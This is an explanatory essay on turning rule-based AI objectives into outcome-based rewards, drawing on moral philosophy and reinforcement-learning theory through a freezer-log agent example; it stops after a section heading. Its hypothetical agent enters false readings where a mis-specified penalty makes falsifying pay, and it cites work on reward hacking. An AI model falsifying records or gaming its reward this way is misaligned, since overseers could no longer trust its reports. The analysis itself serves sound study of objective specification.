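# Converting between rule-based and outcome-based AI objectives

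## Rules, outcomes and what it means to convert one into the other

An AI system's objective is a statement of what its designers want it to do. It can be rule-based or outcome-based. A rule-based objective lists the acts the system must, may or must not perform. An outcome-based objective ranks or scores outcomes and instructs the system to bring about the best one available. "Never give a customer false information" is a rule, while "raise customer satisfaction" names an outcome to score. Converting one form into the other means finding an objective in the new form that can serve the same purpose as the original.

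Moral philosophers and computer scientists have studied the conversion, mostly separately. Philosophers call it consequentializing, which means building a ranking of outcomes that gives the same verdicts on acts as a theory not stated in terms of outcomes. Computer scientists came to it through reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from numerical rewards. Their algorithms need a number to maximise, but designers do not always express what they want as a number.

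Suppose an agent keeps the temperature log of a laboratory freezer. Its task is to close the log at the end of the day, which it can't do while an hourly reading is missing. The designer has added one rule: never falsify a record. Today the three o'clock reading is missing, and the agent has three options. It can check (fetch the true reading from a backup sensor, then close the log), stop (mark the gap and leave the log open), or falsify (enter a plausible number and close the log at once). The designer thinks checking is best, stopping is disappointing, and falsifying is worst.

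An obvious way to turn the rule into an outcome, telling the agent to minimise the number of false records, changes the objective. Suppose two other agents are about to falsify their logs, and the record-keeper could prevent this by making one false entry of its own. The new objective would require that entry, which the rule forbids. Real rules for AI systems can also differ from outcomes in this way. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, lists a few "hard constraints" on what the model may do. These restrict the model's own acts and are not goals for it to promote, so Claude must never assist an attack with biological weapons, but the constraint does not direct it to prevent such attacks. Claude can always satisfy every hard constraint by refusing, just as the record-keeper can always follow its rule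 by stopping.

### Decision processes and expected utility

Researchers usually model an agent's situation as a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in some state and takes an action, and the state and action determine the probability of each possible next state. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives the standard definitions of the terms below from "state" to "expected return". The last three terms come from decision theory.

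| Term | Notation | In the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| State | s | reading missing; reading found; log closed |
| Action | a | check, stop, falsify |
| Policy | π(s), the probability of each action in state s | "if a reading is missing, check" |
| Trajectory | ξ = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …) | everything that happens in one run |
| Reward function | R(s, a, s′), a number for each step from s to s′ | 10 for the step that closes the log |
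| Discount factor | γ, between 0 and 1 | at γ = 0.9, a reward one step later counts for nine tenths |
| Return | G(ξ) = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + … | check, then close: 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 |
| Expected return | J(π), the average of G(ξ) under policy π | 9 for checking, if the sensor always works |
| Utility function | u(o), a number for each whole outcome o | 10 for an honest closed log, 0 for an open one |
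| Lottery | L = (p₁, o₁; p₂, o₂; …), a probability distribution over outcomes | closed with probability 0.8, open with probability 0.2 |
| Expected utility | p₁u(o₁) + p₂u(o₂) + … | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 |

A reward of this kind is called a Markov reward because it depends only on the latest step, whereas a utility function scores the whole course of events. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams et al., 2023) connects the two by treating each full trajectory as an outcome. A policy is then a lottery over trajectories, and the return is one possible utility function, the discounted sum of the rewards at each step. Other utility functions can score patterns that no single step shows, such as whether the agent later corrected a mistake. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem gives the conditions under which preferences among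 lotteries are equivalent to maximising expected utility.

Conversion depends heavily on what counts as part of an outcome. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing*, philosophers now typically include everything that would be the case if the agent performed the act, not only its later effects. A log that ends with a true reading and one that ends with an invented reading are therefore different outcomes, even if the numbers match and nobody notices the invention.

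### Three standards of success

Whether a conversion succeeds depends on what the new objective has to match. The least demanding standard is that it has the same best policy as the original in one environment, meaning the states and actions with their probabilities, without an objective. This standard is easy to meet because, as *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) proves, any policy in any environment is optimal under some reward function. If the policy picks one action in each state, a reward of 1 for that action and 0 for any other is enough. Optimality is also a weak property by itself, since a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal.

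Extensional equivalence is much stricter. It requires two objectives to permit and prohibit the same acts in every environment, including cases the designer never thought about. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the corresponding condition for moral theories is that they give the same verdicts in every possible world. An outcome-based objective permits an act when no available alternative has a higher-ranked outcome.

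Converting a rule into a reward can also remove permissions. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) consider tasks that consist of a set of acceptable policies, and distinguish two ways for a reward to capture such a set. On the strict reading, every acceptable policy earns the top return and every other policy earns less. On the loose reading, acceptable policies may earn different returns as long as each beats every unacceptable one. Their example has two states and two actions, so there are four deterministic policies. Only the policy that takes the second action in both states is unacceptable. Any reward that makes the three acceptable policies equally good makes the unacceptable one equally good too. The loose reading is easy to satisfy by giving the second action a lower reward in each state, but an agent that maximises this reward can no longer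 choose among all three acceptable policies.

The most demanding standard requires both objectives to order all policies, good and bad, the same way in every environment. As Skalse and Abate note, two rewards that order all policies alike also agree on the best ones, but two rewards can agree on the best policies and order the rest differently. For example, suppose the reward in the laboratory is 10 for closing the log, minus a penalty for a false entry, with a discount factor of 0.9. Checking takes an extra step, so it returns 9, while stopping returns 0. Falsifying closes the log immediately and returns 10 minus the penalty.

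| Policy | Designer's ranking | Return, penalty 4 | Return, penalty 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check | best | 9 | 9 |
| Stop | middle | 0 | 0 |
| Falsify | worst | 6 | −5 |

With no penalty, falsifying would return 10 and beat checking, because it is faster and later rewards are discounted. A penalty of 4 is enough to make checking the best policy, so the conversion meets the least demanding standard. It still gets the ordering wrong, since it ranks falsifying above stopping. The agent's behaviour doesn't reveal this while the backup sensor works. When the sensor breaks, the agent can no longer check, so its best remaining policy is to falsify, and the reward no longer matches the rule on which acts are permitted.

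A penalty of 15 puts the three policies in the designer's order in this environment, but it may not do so in others. Suppose the sensor is broken and tomorrow's log cannot open until today's is closed. Making one false entry now and closing the log honestly at the next step returns −5 + 0.9 × 10 = 4, while stopping returns 0.

An objective's ranking of policies matters even among policies that nobody wants. Abel and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid that contains a goal and a fire. If the task is only "reach the goal as quickly as possible", it does not distinguish an agent that walks straight into the fire from one that stays harmlessly at the start. Subramani and colleagues add that training often fails to find the best policy, and then the ranking of the others decides what the agent learns. For example, under the penalty of 4, a record-keeper that has not yet mastered the backup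 sensor would improve its score by switching from stopping to falsifying.

The ordering standard can also require more than a rule-based objective contains. The rule "never falsify a record" divides policies into compliant and non-compliant, but doesn't specify whether one false entry is better than ten. The designer of the freezer log does have a full ranking in mind. When a designer has only the rules, extensional equivalence is the natural test, and any finer ordering in the converted objective is added by the conversion.

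"In every environment" can mean that each environment gets its own reward function, or that a single reward function works in all of them. Subramani and colleagues allow the first when they compare ways of specifying objectives. A developer who sends one trained agent to many laboratories needs the second, which is harder. Skalse and Abate describe a simple case of the difference. A reward that depends on the next state can always be replaced by one that depends only on the state and the action, by averaging over the possible next states. The two rewards are then fully equivalent, but only under the probabilities used for the average. Suppose there is no penalty, and software in the laboratory rejects half of all false entries, which leaves the log open permanently. A reward of 10 for closing the log is then worth 5 on average to an agent that falsifies, so the designer could assign a reward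 of 5 to falsifying itself. In a laboratory without the software, falsifying earns 10 under the original reward but still 5 under the replacement. If checking is worth 9, falsifying is the better act under the original and checking is better under the replacement.

### The written objective, the training signal and the policy

All of these standards compare written objectives. An AI system in use has gone through two further stages, in which the training process turns some version of the designer's objective into a signal and then produces a policy. Each stage can depart from the one before. Abel and colleagues illustrate the first step with a thought experiment in which a designer, Alice, has a task in mind and needs a signal to convey it to a learning agent, Bob. They treat reward as one such signal. Alice may know her task perfectly well and still find that no reward function conveys it.

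For the record-keeper, the written objective is the task together with the rule. The training signal might be a program that adds 10 for a closed log and subtracts 15 when it detects a false entry. The policy is whatever the trained agent does. If the program misses false entries made at night, the signal already differs from the rule. If the program is perfect but every training example was from daytime, the agent may have learned only not to falsify entries by day. The mathematics of conversion applies directly to the step from written objective to signal, and only indirectly to the step from signal to policy.

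Developers of large AI models face both steps. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) describes the Model Spec, the company's public document on intended model behaviour, as "an interface, not an implementation". The document contained hard rules and defaults, and users and developers could override only the defaults. OpenAI acknowledged that its models did not yet fully follow the text. Training can lag behind a revision or accidentally teach something contrary to it, and it cannot cover every situation. A model can also give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations. Askell and colleagues likewise warn that Claude's behaviour might not always match its constitution.

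Conversion matters in practice because developers have good reasons to write rules, but reinforcement learning requires numerical rewards. Askell and colleagues say that rules are predictable, make violations easy to identify, and are hard to argue a model out of. They also warn that rules often fail to anticipate every situation and can lead to poor results when a model follows them rigidly. A developer who uses reinforcement learning to teach a rule has to express it as a reward, and the public gets the policy that the reward produced. An error in the conversion can go unnoticed for as long as the backup sensor works.

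There are three main views on how far such a conversion can succeed. The first is that every plausible rule-based objective has an outcome-based counterpart that gives the same verdict in every possible case, provided the ranking of outcomes can consider the acts themselves and who performs them. The second is that only rules with the right structure convert, because a ranking of outcomes has to satisfy conditions that some reasonable rules violate, and a sum of rewards has to satisfy even more. The third is that the verdicts may well match but the reasons are lost, because the original objective rules out the false entry for being a falsification, while the converted objective rules it out because some other outcome scores higher.

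## The view that every rule can be rewritten as a ranking of outcomes

In 1993 the philosopher Jamie Dreier described a simple way to turn a moral theory into an outcome-based one, which is to treat the features of acts that the theory considers relevant as part of the acts' consequences. If the theory forbids breaking promises, its counterpart counts a broken promise as a bad consequence. Portmore (2007), in *Consequentializing moral theories*, argued that this method works for any plausible theory. In 2011 Dreier stated the general claim as the extensional equivalence thesis, which holds that every plausible moral view has a consequentialist counterpart that judges acts by their outcomes and agrees with the original view about every act. Before Dreier described this method, Oddie and Milne (1991), in *Act and value*, had studied whether expected value can represent moral theories.

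The restriction to "plausible" theories matters. Campbell Brown has argued that some theories have no outcome-based counterpart, such as those on which every available act can be wrong, and Dreier replies that such theories are implausible. Baumann, in *Going Algorithmic*, points out that the thesis would become uninteresting if its defenders dismissed too many theories this way.

### The recipe step by step

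Philosophers call the detailed version the Footian Procedure, after Philippa Foot, who traced the appeal of utilitarianism to the idea that preferring the worse of two outcomes is always a mistake. For the freezer log, it works as follows.

1. Describe the outcome of each available act in full, including the act itself. The outcome of falsifying is then "the log is closed and the record-keeper has falsified a reading".
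2. Apply the original rule to each act. It permits checking and stopping, and forbids falsifying.
3. Rank the outcome of every permitted act above the outcome of every forbidden one.
4. Replace the rule with the instruction to choose an act whose outcome no available alternative outranks.

The procedure then repeats these steps for every possible choice. The new objective must match the old one, because the old one determined the ranking. This stage requires only an order, not numbers.

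Including an act in its own outcome is more reasonable than it may seem. Dreier calls having told a lie a "constitutive" consequence of lying, rather than a causal one. Baumann contrasts this with an older proposal by Andrew Oldenquist, who treated lying as a causal consequence of speaking in a certain way. Oldenquist's proposal stretches the meaning of "consequence" so far that the word no longer refers to the same thing. Dreier's version assumes only that what an agent has done is one of the facts about how things turned out.

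Optional acts are harder to capture in a ranking. The designer thinks checking is better than stopping, but the rule permits both. If the ranking puts checking above stopping, the new objective forbids stopping whenever the agent could check. If the two tie, the objective no longer reflects the designer's preference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers usually deal with optional acts by using two rankings, and forbid an act only if some alternative beats it on both. In the laboratory example, one ranking could be "check, stop, falsify" and the other could put checking and stopping level, with falsifying below. Stopping is permitted because checking beats it only on the first ranking, while falsifying is forbidden because checking beats it on both. This gives the same verdicts as the rule, but the agent no longer maximises a single quantity.

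### Whose false entry, and when

Now suppose the sensor is broken and five other record-keepers are about to falsify their logs. One false entry by our record-keeper would stop all five. Under a neutral ranking, which counts false records no matter who makes them, one is better than five, so our record-keeper should make the false entry, even though the rule still forbids it.

Counting this agent's false entry as worse than everyone else's, perhaps ten times worse, doesn't solve the problem, because the others are under the same rule. If they use the same ranking, any of them should now falsify to prevent this agent from doing so. Nathan Howard's *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View* (2022) sets out a case from Mark Schroeder that shows why no choice of weights can help. In a version with three record-keepers, A, B and C, each could falsify to stop the other two. Here "A" stands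 for the outcome in which only A falsifies, and "BC" for the outcome in which B and C do.

- The rule forbids A to falsify even to stop B and C, so BC must rank above A.
- It forbids B to falsify even to stop A and C, so AC must rank above B.
- More false records are worse than fewer, so B ranks above BC and A ranks above AC.

Together these give B > BC > A > AC > B, so the outcome B would have to rank above itself.

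The usual solution is an agent-relative ranking. A's ranking puts BC above A and B's ranking puts AC above B, which is consistent because the rankings are separate. A's ranking expresses how outcomes compare from A's position, not how they affect A's welfare. Its defenders argue that agents have a special responsibility for what they themselves do. Louise (2004), in *Relativity of Value and the Consequentialist Umbrella*, asked whether the real difference between consequentialist and other theories lies in their approach to value. Louise also noted that a relative ranking refers to "the agent", whoever that is, rather than a named individual. All the record-keepers can therefore receive the same instruction, "avoid false entries of your own", and still rank the same events differently.

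Howard proposes keeping a single neutral ranking by distinguishing outcomes according to how they appear to the agent. "I falsify" is a different outcome from "record-keeper A falsifies", even when the speaker is A. Only A can face the first-person outcome in which A falsifies, so ranking it at the bottom has no effect on what B or C should do. The chain above no longer holds, because it relied on A's choice and B's choice containing the same outcomes. Howard presents this as proof that such a ranking is consistent, and treats its justification as a separate question. In software, the two solutions are nearly equivalent. A developer can give each agent its own reward function, or give all of them one function with an input that indicates whether the entry was the agent's own.

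An agent-relative ranking still fails when the false entries the agent could prevent are its own. Suppose the agent is a record-keeper, and a fault in its data-entry routine will cause it to make five false entries at the next step, when it will have no further choice. It could reset the routine by making one false entry now. Each of its false entries carries the same penalty P, and γ is the discount factor.

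- Falsifying now returns −P.
- Refusing returns −5γP, because the five penalties arrive one step later.

Falsifying has the higher return whenever 5γ > 1, or γ > 0.2. At γ = 0.9, falsifying returns −P and the alternative returns −4.5P. Increasing the penalty makes no difference, because P multiplies both returns. Lowering the discount factor helps only up to a point. At γ = 0.2, the reward no longer favours falsifying to prevent five later entries, but it still favours falsifying to prevent six, and the return from honestly checking a missing reading has dropped from 9 to 2. At γ = 0, the agent ignores the future and has no reason to check rather than stop.

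The ranking therefore also has to be relative to time, a step Louise discusses too. At nine o'clock, the agent's ranking puts a false entry it makes at nine below everything else, and at ten o'clock a new ranking does the same for a false entry it makes at ten. The table shows what each refinement adds. In all three cases, the sensor is broken, so the agent can only falsify or stop, and any false entries the ranking counts matter more than closing the log.

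| What the ranking considers | A false entry prevents nothing | It prevents five by others | It prevents five of the agent's own, later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only whether the log is closed | Falsify | Falsify | Falsify |
| False entries by anyone | Stop | Falsify | Falsify |
| The agent's own false entries, at any time | Stop | Stop | Falsify |
| The agent's own false entry now | Stop | Stop | Stop |

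In the discussion below *(Almost) every moral theory can be represented by a utility function*, an online post about a similar result by the philosopher Martin Peterson, a commenter named Carl objects that if rankings are relative to time, an agent with an absolute ban on lying would need a new utility function at almost every moment. The word "now" makes these different rankings look like one. Another commenter replies that a single function could assign infinite disutility to any history in which the agent ever lies. Such an agent would never lie now to avoid lying later, because it could avoid lying at both times. The reply works only when the agent can avoid lying altogether. In the case of the faulty routine, both options lead to at least one false entry, so both score minus infinity and the function ranks refusing no higher than the alternative.

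### Rewards that copy the policy

The faulty routine caused trouble because the reward counted false entries. A reward can instead score each choice by whether it complies with the rule. This is the method described earlier for making any policy optimal, with the agent receiving +1 when it does what the desired policy would do and −1 otherwise. An agent that always complies has a return of 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − γ), or 10 at γ = 0.9. The reward never exceeds +1 in any state, so the agent can't make up for a deviation later. With the faulty routine, refusing returns 10, while falsifying and then complying returns −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8. The later false entries don't reduce the agent's return, because it has no choice about them.

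The construction works only if runs go on forever or have a fixed length, since otherwise an agent could break the rule once to prolong the run and collect more rewards. If the rule permits several acts in a state, the designer can give +1 to each of them, and all compliant policies then have the same return. As long as every state has at least one permitted act, the construction exactly matches any rule that lists the permitted acts state by state. It doesn't cover the task from Abel and colleagues described earlier, in which the second action was acceptable in either state but not in both.

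This reward succeeds only by copying the desired policy. The designer has to know what that policy does in every state before writing the reward, and an agent with that information could follow the policy without any reward. If a new laboratory has a different kind of backup sensor, a reward for honestly closed logs still gives the agent a reason to learn to use the sensor, but the copying reward gives no guidance until someone decides what the desired policy would do there. The copying reward also loses the designer's ranking of the other options. When the sensor works, stopping and falsifying both earn −1 because the desired policy would do neither.

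Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, make a related criticism of defining goals by behaviour. The reward hypothesis is that all goals can be understood as maximising the expected sum of a numerical reward. They argue that if a goal is just a pattern of behaviour, the agent's computation only carries out that pattern or expresses it in another form. They prefer to state goals as preferences over histories, where a history is everything the agent has observed and done so far, which makes the conversion more informative.

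Let u(h) be the utility of a history h. When the agent takes a further step t, give it a reward equal to the change in utility:

r(t; h) = u(h followed by t) − u(h)

When these rewards are added without discounting, the intermediate values cancel, leaving the utility of the final history minus that of the starting one. Maximising the expected sum of rewards is therefore the same as maximising expected utility. In the laboratory, let u be 10 for a history with a closed log and no false entries, and 0 for any other history. The step that closes the log then earns 10 if every entry was true and 0 if any was invented, even though the step looks the same in both cases. Unlike the copying reward, this reward doesn't require the designer to know the best policy in advance. An agent in an unfamiliar laboratory can work out how to produce an honest log.

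The main drawback of this conversion is the memory it requires. Bowling and colleagues note that calculating the reward generally requires a complete record of the past, which a limited agent or observer may not be able to keep. The utility function can also be enormous. In *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) point out that the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions alone allow every trajectory to have a score unrelated to the others, so the best policy may depend on everything that has happened. With three options at each of 24 hourly steps, there are about 282 billion possible action sequences to score.

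### Shah's argument that all behaviour maximises some utility

A rule that specifies an action for every situation determines a policy, and the copying method extends to utility functions over whole histories. Rohin Shah's *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018) sets U(h, a) to 1 if the policy would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise, so every policy maximises some utility function. This applies equally to a policy of keeping honest records and a policy of falsifying them every Tuesday. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* makes the same point with a creature that only twitches, which also counts as maximising expected utility.

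Shah argued that expected utility maximisation excludes no behaviour, so it can't by itself imply that an agent pursues goals. If an observer sees only the agent's choices in a world without chance, most of the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions don't apply. The remaining condition is that preferences be transitive (if X is preferred to Y and Y to Z, then X is preferred to Z), and the observer can always meet it by ranking the history the agent chose at the top. Shah was replying to some people who had concluded from coherence arguments that a highly intelligent system would have to pursue goals in the single-minded way that makes it dangerous. Coherence arguments show that an agent whose choices don't fit expected utility theory is following a dominated strategy, meaning that some other strategy never does worse and in at least one situation certainly does better.

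In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), Richard Ngo broadly agreed with Shah but thought the issue more complicated. AI Impacts accepted that any behaviour fits some utility function but argued that coherence still creates pressure towards goal-directed behaviour. Neither response disputes the construction, which extends the first view to any behaviour. The construction also exposes a weakness in that view, because if the twitching creature has a utility function too, we learn nothing about a rule by finding that it has one.

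### From outcomes back to rules

An outcome-based objective can also be rewritten as a rule. *(Almost) every moral theory can be represented by a utility function*, a post on Peterson's result, presents an argument for consequentialism based on an asymmetry between theories. According to this argument, outcome-based theories can account for duties and rights, but theories of duty can't account for the basic moral importance of consequences. Commenters objected that "always choose the act that maximises utility" is itself a rule. An agent that follows it does everything an outcome-based objective requires.

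This rule is short, but it refers to outcomes. Benjamin Sachs has suggested a conversion that doesn't, consisting of a list of commands with one for each verdict of the original theory. For the earlier laboratory reward with a penalty of 15 for a false entry, the list would include:

- If a reading is missing and the sensor works, check.
- If the sensor is broken, stop.
- If the sensor is broken and tomorrow's log can't open until today's is closed, make one false entry.

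The last command overrides the one before it and states an exception that was hard to see in the numbers. The drawback is that such lists are long. Shelly Kagan has compared them to a shopping list, and Baumann adds that commands for single cases hardly amount to a moral theory. Some commands can be merged. If the original theory never permits torture for its own sake, one general prohibition covers every such case. But most kinds of act, including lying, are sometimes best and sometimes not. For these, Baumann suggests using the philosopher W. D. Ross's idea of prima facie duties. Such a duty holds unless a weightier one overrides it, so the converted theory can keep a general duty not to lie and let other duties outweigh it whenever the original theory favours a lie. Paul Hurley instead proposes copying the ranking of outcomes onto the acts themselves, so that some acts are simply better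 than others.

A converted theory also needs a principle that explains its verdicts. Portmore has shown how to "Kantianize" utilitarianism, keeping its verdicts but explaining them with Kant's principle that people must always treat humanity as an end and never merely as a means. The conversion adds the claim that people do this exactly when they give everyone's interests equal consideration in maximising total utility.

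Portmore thought almost any fundamental principle could be used in this way, but Baumann finds this too optimistic. Suppose a theory says that acts are right because they benefit God's chosen people, and specifies who those people are. This theory can't match utilitarianism, which sometimes requires one of the chosen to suffer for the greater benefit of others. The method works only with principles vague enough to take on new content. "Bring about the best outcome" is also such a principle if what makes an outcome best is left unspecified.

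### Does convertibility make the distinction empty?

If rules convert into rankings and rankings into rules, they may differ only in notation. Dreier accepts this conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs the argument as follows. Every plausible non-consequentialist theory has a consequentialist counterpart that gives the same verdict in every possible case. Theories that agree in every possible case are notational variants, just as 100 degrees Celsius and 212 degrees Fahrenheit are the same temperature. The distinction between the two kinds of theory is therefore empty, and consequentialism has no special appeal. Dreier bases the second step on the claim that people have no idea of a good outcome independent of their idea of what to choose, or at least none definite enough to conflict with it.

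S. Andrew Schroeder stresses in *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* (2017) that whether a theory has a consequentialist counterpart is a different question from whether anyone should adopt it. People also convert theories for different reasons. Some philosophers want a version of consequentialism they can believe in, and would consider the project a failure if the distinction between consequentialist and nonconsequentialist theories were empty. Others have practical purposes. Seth Lazar, for example, converts a theory of duties so that he can apply the tools of decision theory to cases with incomplete information. Engineers who need a reward function have a similar purpose, and as long as the two forms give the same verdicts, any deeper difference between them doesn't matter to the engineers.

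One objection to Dreier is that a ranking of outcomes doesn't always determine what an agent ought to do. In an example by Frank Jackson, a person can raise both arms, either one or neither. Raising both would have wonderful results, raising only the left would have dreadful ones, and the other two options are acceptable. Although the person could raise both, they won't raise the right arm if they raise the left. Some theorists say the person should not raise the left arm, because the result would be dreadful. Others say the person should, because it is part of the best thing they could do. Both sides rank the outcomes identically, so "has the best outcome" and "ought to be done" can't name the same property.

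Another reply limits what counts as part of an outcome. Shah's construction and the Footian Procedure both need a ranking that can depend on the act, the agent, the time and the whole history. *A simple toy coherence theorem* uses a much narrower notion of outcome, in which only final states have value. An agent whose choices between final states run in a circle is then inconsistent, because no assignment of values makes its policy optimal.

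Under this restriction, the honest record-keeper's choices are inconsistent. Suppose the final state includes only the numbers in the log and whether the log is closed, and that an invented reading would happen to match the true one. When the sensor works, the record-keeper closes the log rather than leaving it open. When the sensor is broken and the only way to close the log is to invent the reading, it leaves the log open, even though the closed log would be the same as before. No ranking of these two final states fits both choices. A ranking is possible again if the final state also includes where each reading came from.

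The distinction therefore has content once there is a limit on what outcomes may include, but that limit needs its own justification. Philosophers who reject all limits can keep the extensional equivalence thesis if they accept, as Dreier does, that it is empty. Developers don't have that choice, because a training program can reward only what it can detect. If it can read the finished log but not the sensor, it can't distinguish a true reading from an invented one that matches, so no reward it calculates will express a rule against inventing readings.

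## The view that only rules with the right structure can be rewritten

Whether a rule can be converted depends on what counts as a ranking of outcomes. In *Consequentialize This*, Brown (2011) adopts one definition and proves which moral theories fit it. Brown defines an outcome as a whole possible world, including the act itself. A ranking must compare every pair of worlds, contain no cycles and be the same for everyone. A theory is consequentialist if there is exactly one such ranking on which the permitted acts in every choice are those with the highest-ranked outcomes. Brown sets aside why the acts are right, to make conversion as easy as possible.

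### Brown's three conditions

Let Rᵢ(S) be the options in a set S that a theory permits agent i to choose. Brown proves that a theory has a ranking of this kind if and only if it meets three conditions.

- **Agent neutrality:** Rᵢ(S) = Rⱼ(S). Any two agents who face the same options have the same permissions.
- **No moral dilemmas:** Rᵢ(S) is never empty. Every choice includes at least one permitted option.
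- **Dominance:** if x and y are both available in S and in T, and the theory permits x but not y in S, then it doesn't permit y in T. Once x has made y wrong, y is wrong whenever x is available.

The proof builds the ranking from choices between two options. One option ranks at least as high as another if the theory permits choosing it when the other is the only alternative. Because there are no dilemmas, every pair gets a ranking, and dominance then prevents the rankings from forming a cycle.

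Theories that treat rights as limits on each agent's own conduct violate agent neutrality. Nair (2019), in *Fault Lines in Ethical Theory*, gives a simple example with two potential murderers, which also works for record-keepers. Suppose that if A doesn't falsify a record, B will, and if B doesn't, A will, so the only two possible outcomes are that A falsifies or that B does. To forbid A to falsify, the ranking must put B's falsification higher, and to forbid B, it must put A's higher. It can't do both, and if the two tie, it forbids neither. Unlike the earlier case with three record-keepers, this example doesn't require assuming that two false records are worse than one. Nair also points out that a tied ranking still permits each agent to refrain, which limits the argument.

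Absolute prohibitions can break the second condition. Suppose the designer adds the rule "never leave a log open overnight", and the sensor fails. The record-keeper must either falsify the log or leave it open, and the rules forbid both. No ranking of outcomes can rule out both, because one always ranks at least as high as the other.

For dominance, Brown uses a theory that permits any act producing at least 80% of the greatest available well-being. If the options produce 100, 80 and 120, the minimum is 96, so the option worth 80 is forbidden. If 60 replaces the 120, the minimum drops to 80, and the same option becomes permissible even though the 100 is still available. The two rankings that philosophers use for optional acts can cause the same problem. Ted Sider's version permits an act if it produces the most total well-being, either for everyone or for everyone except the agent. If three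 outcomes give the agent and one other person well-being of (1, 1), (0, 1) and (1, 0), the theory permits the first two and forbids the third. When only the last two are available, it permits both.

### Ways around the conditions

The obvious reply on agent neutrality is to use the agent-relative rankings described earlier. Brown considers a single ranking of pairs, each consisting of a world and an agent. Many such rankings can match the same rule, because each agent's choices depend only on how that agent's own outcomes compare. Moving all of one agent's outcomes up or down relative to another's changes no verdict. Brown concludes that theories using these rankings don't identify one thing, the good, for everyone to maximise. This is a reason not to call them consequentialist, but it needn't be a problem for a developer, who needs only one ranking that matches the rule.

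Howard's reply relies on Brown's admission that the condition has force only if different agents can face the same outcomes. With the first-person outcomes of *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View*, described earlier, no two agents ever face the same outcome, so the condition has no force.

Dreier rejects theories with dilemmas as implausible. Martin Peterson instead accommodates dilemmas by allowing a circular ranking of outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with three acts whose outcomes each rank below one of the others, so that all three acts are wrong. The dilemma over the open log has only two options, so each one's outcome would have to rank above the other's, and "ranks above" would then mean little more than "makes the other option wrong".

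Brown argues that gaps in the ranking don't produce dilemmas either. An option is one of the best if no alternative is better, even if some alternatives can't be compared with it. Any finite set of options contains at least one like this, and a theory that forbade choosing it would hardly be maximising the good.

Brown welcomes the fact that not all rules can be converted, because it shows that consequentialism is not an empty doctrine. For example, consequentialism rules out moral dilemmas, and Brown thinks it is right to do so.

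### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

Brown's theorem covers choices in which each act has one definite outcome. An agent that doesn't know whether the backup sensor will work has to compare lotteries, and a ranking of outcomes is not enough to do that. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem gives the conditions for expressing preferences among lotteries as numbers. In the table, L, M and N are lotteries, L ≽ M means that L is at least as good as M, and L ~ M means that they are equally good. The lottery pL + (1 − p)N gives L with probability p and N otherwise.

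| Axiom | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | L ≽ M or M ≽ L | Any two lotteries can be compared |
| Transitivity | If L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N | Preferences don't run in a circle |
| Independence | For 0 < p < 1, L ≽ M exactly when pL + (1 − p)N ≽ pM + (1 − p)N | Adding the same chance of something else to both sides changes nothing |
| Continuity | If L ≽ M ≽ N, then pL + (1 − p)N ~ M for some p from 0 to 1 | Some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the one in the middle |

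Preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that L ≽ M exactly when L has at least as much expected utility as M. The function is unique except for the choice of zero point and unit.

Continuity lets the designer turn a ranking into numbers. Suppose the designer ranks checking above stopping and stopping above falsifying, and assigns checking a utility of 1 and falsifying a utility of 0. The utility of stopping is then the probability p at which the designer is indifferent between stopping and a gamble that gives checking with probability p and falsifying otherwise.

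The theorem is consistent with Shah's construction, in which every policy maximises some utility function. Shah's function only has to match what the agent does, whereas the theorem's function has to match the designer's preferences between all pairs of lotteries, including many the agent will never face.

### From utility to a reward for each step

The Markov Reward Theorem of Bowling and colleagues states when a Markov reward can replace a utility function over whole histories. It adds a fifth axiom, called temporal γ-indifference. Let t·h be the history that starts with step t and continues with h. The axiom requires every step t to have a discount γ(t) between 0 and 1, such that placing t before two alternatives multiplies the difference in value between them by γ(t). Preferences contain no numbers to multiply, so Bowling and colleagues write the condition as indifference between two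 lotteries:

1/(1 + γ(t)) (t·L) + γ(t)/(1 + γ(t)) M ~ 1/(1 + γ(t)) (t·M) + γ(t)/(1 + γ(t)) L

When γ(t) = 1, all the weights are one half. The agent then faces an equal chance of L or M, and is indifferent to which of them the extra step would delay.

Preferences satisfy the five axioms if and only if there are a utility function u, a reward r and a discount γ for which u represents the preferences as before, the empty history has utility 0, and

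u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

In the laboratory, let checking earn 0 and closing the log earn 10, with a discount of 0.9 for both. The calculation starts from the last step.

- Closing the log: u(close) = 10 + 0.9 × 0 = 10.
- Checking and then closing: u(check·close) = 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.

If leaving the log open is worth 0, then checking and leaving it open is also worth 0. The extra step reduces the difference in value between closing the log and leaving it open from 10 to 9, as the axiom requires.

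The designer therefore has to specify only one reward and one discount for each kind of step, instead of a separate score for each of 282 billion action sequences. Bowling and colleagues also give an algorithm that finds these numbers from preferences about single steps and steps performed twice. If performing a step once is worth 10 and performing it twice in a row is worth 19, its discount is 19/10 − 1 = 0.9.

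The axiom doesn't allow any step to reverse the ranking of what follows it. Suppose the designer normally wants the log closed, but wants it left open after an invented reading so that someone will investigate. Inventing a reading would need a negative discount, which the axiom rules out. Because the rule depends on the past, a Markov reward can express it only if the closing step itself shows where the reading came from.

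### Which rules break which axioms

Each axiom excludes a recognisable kind of rule.

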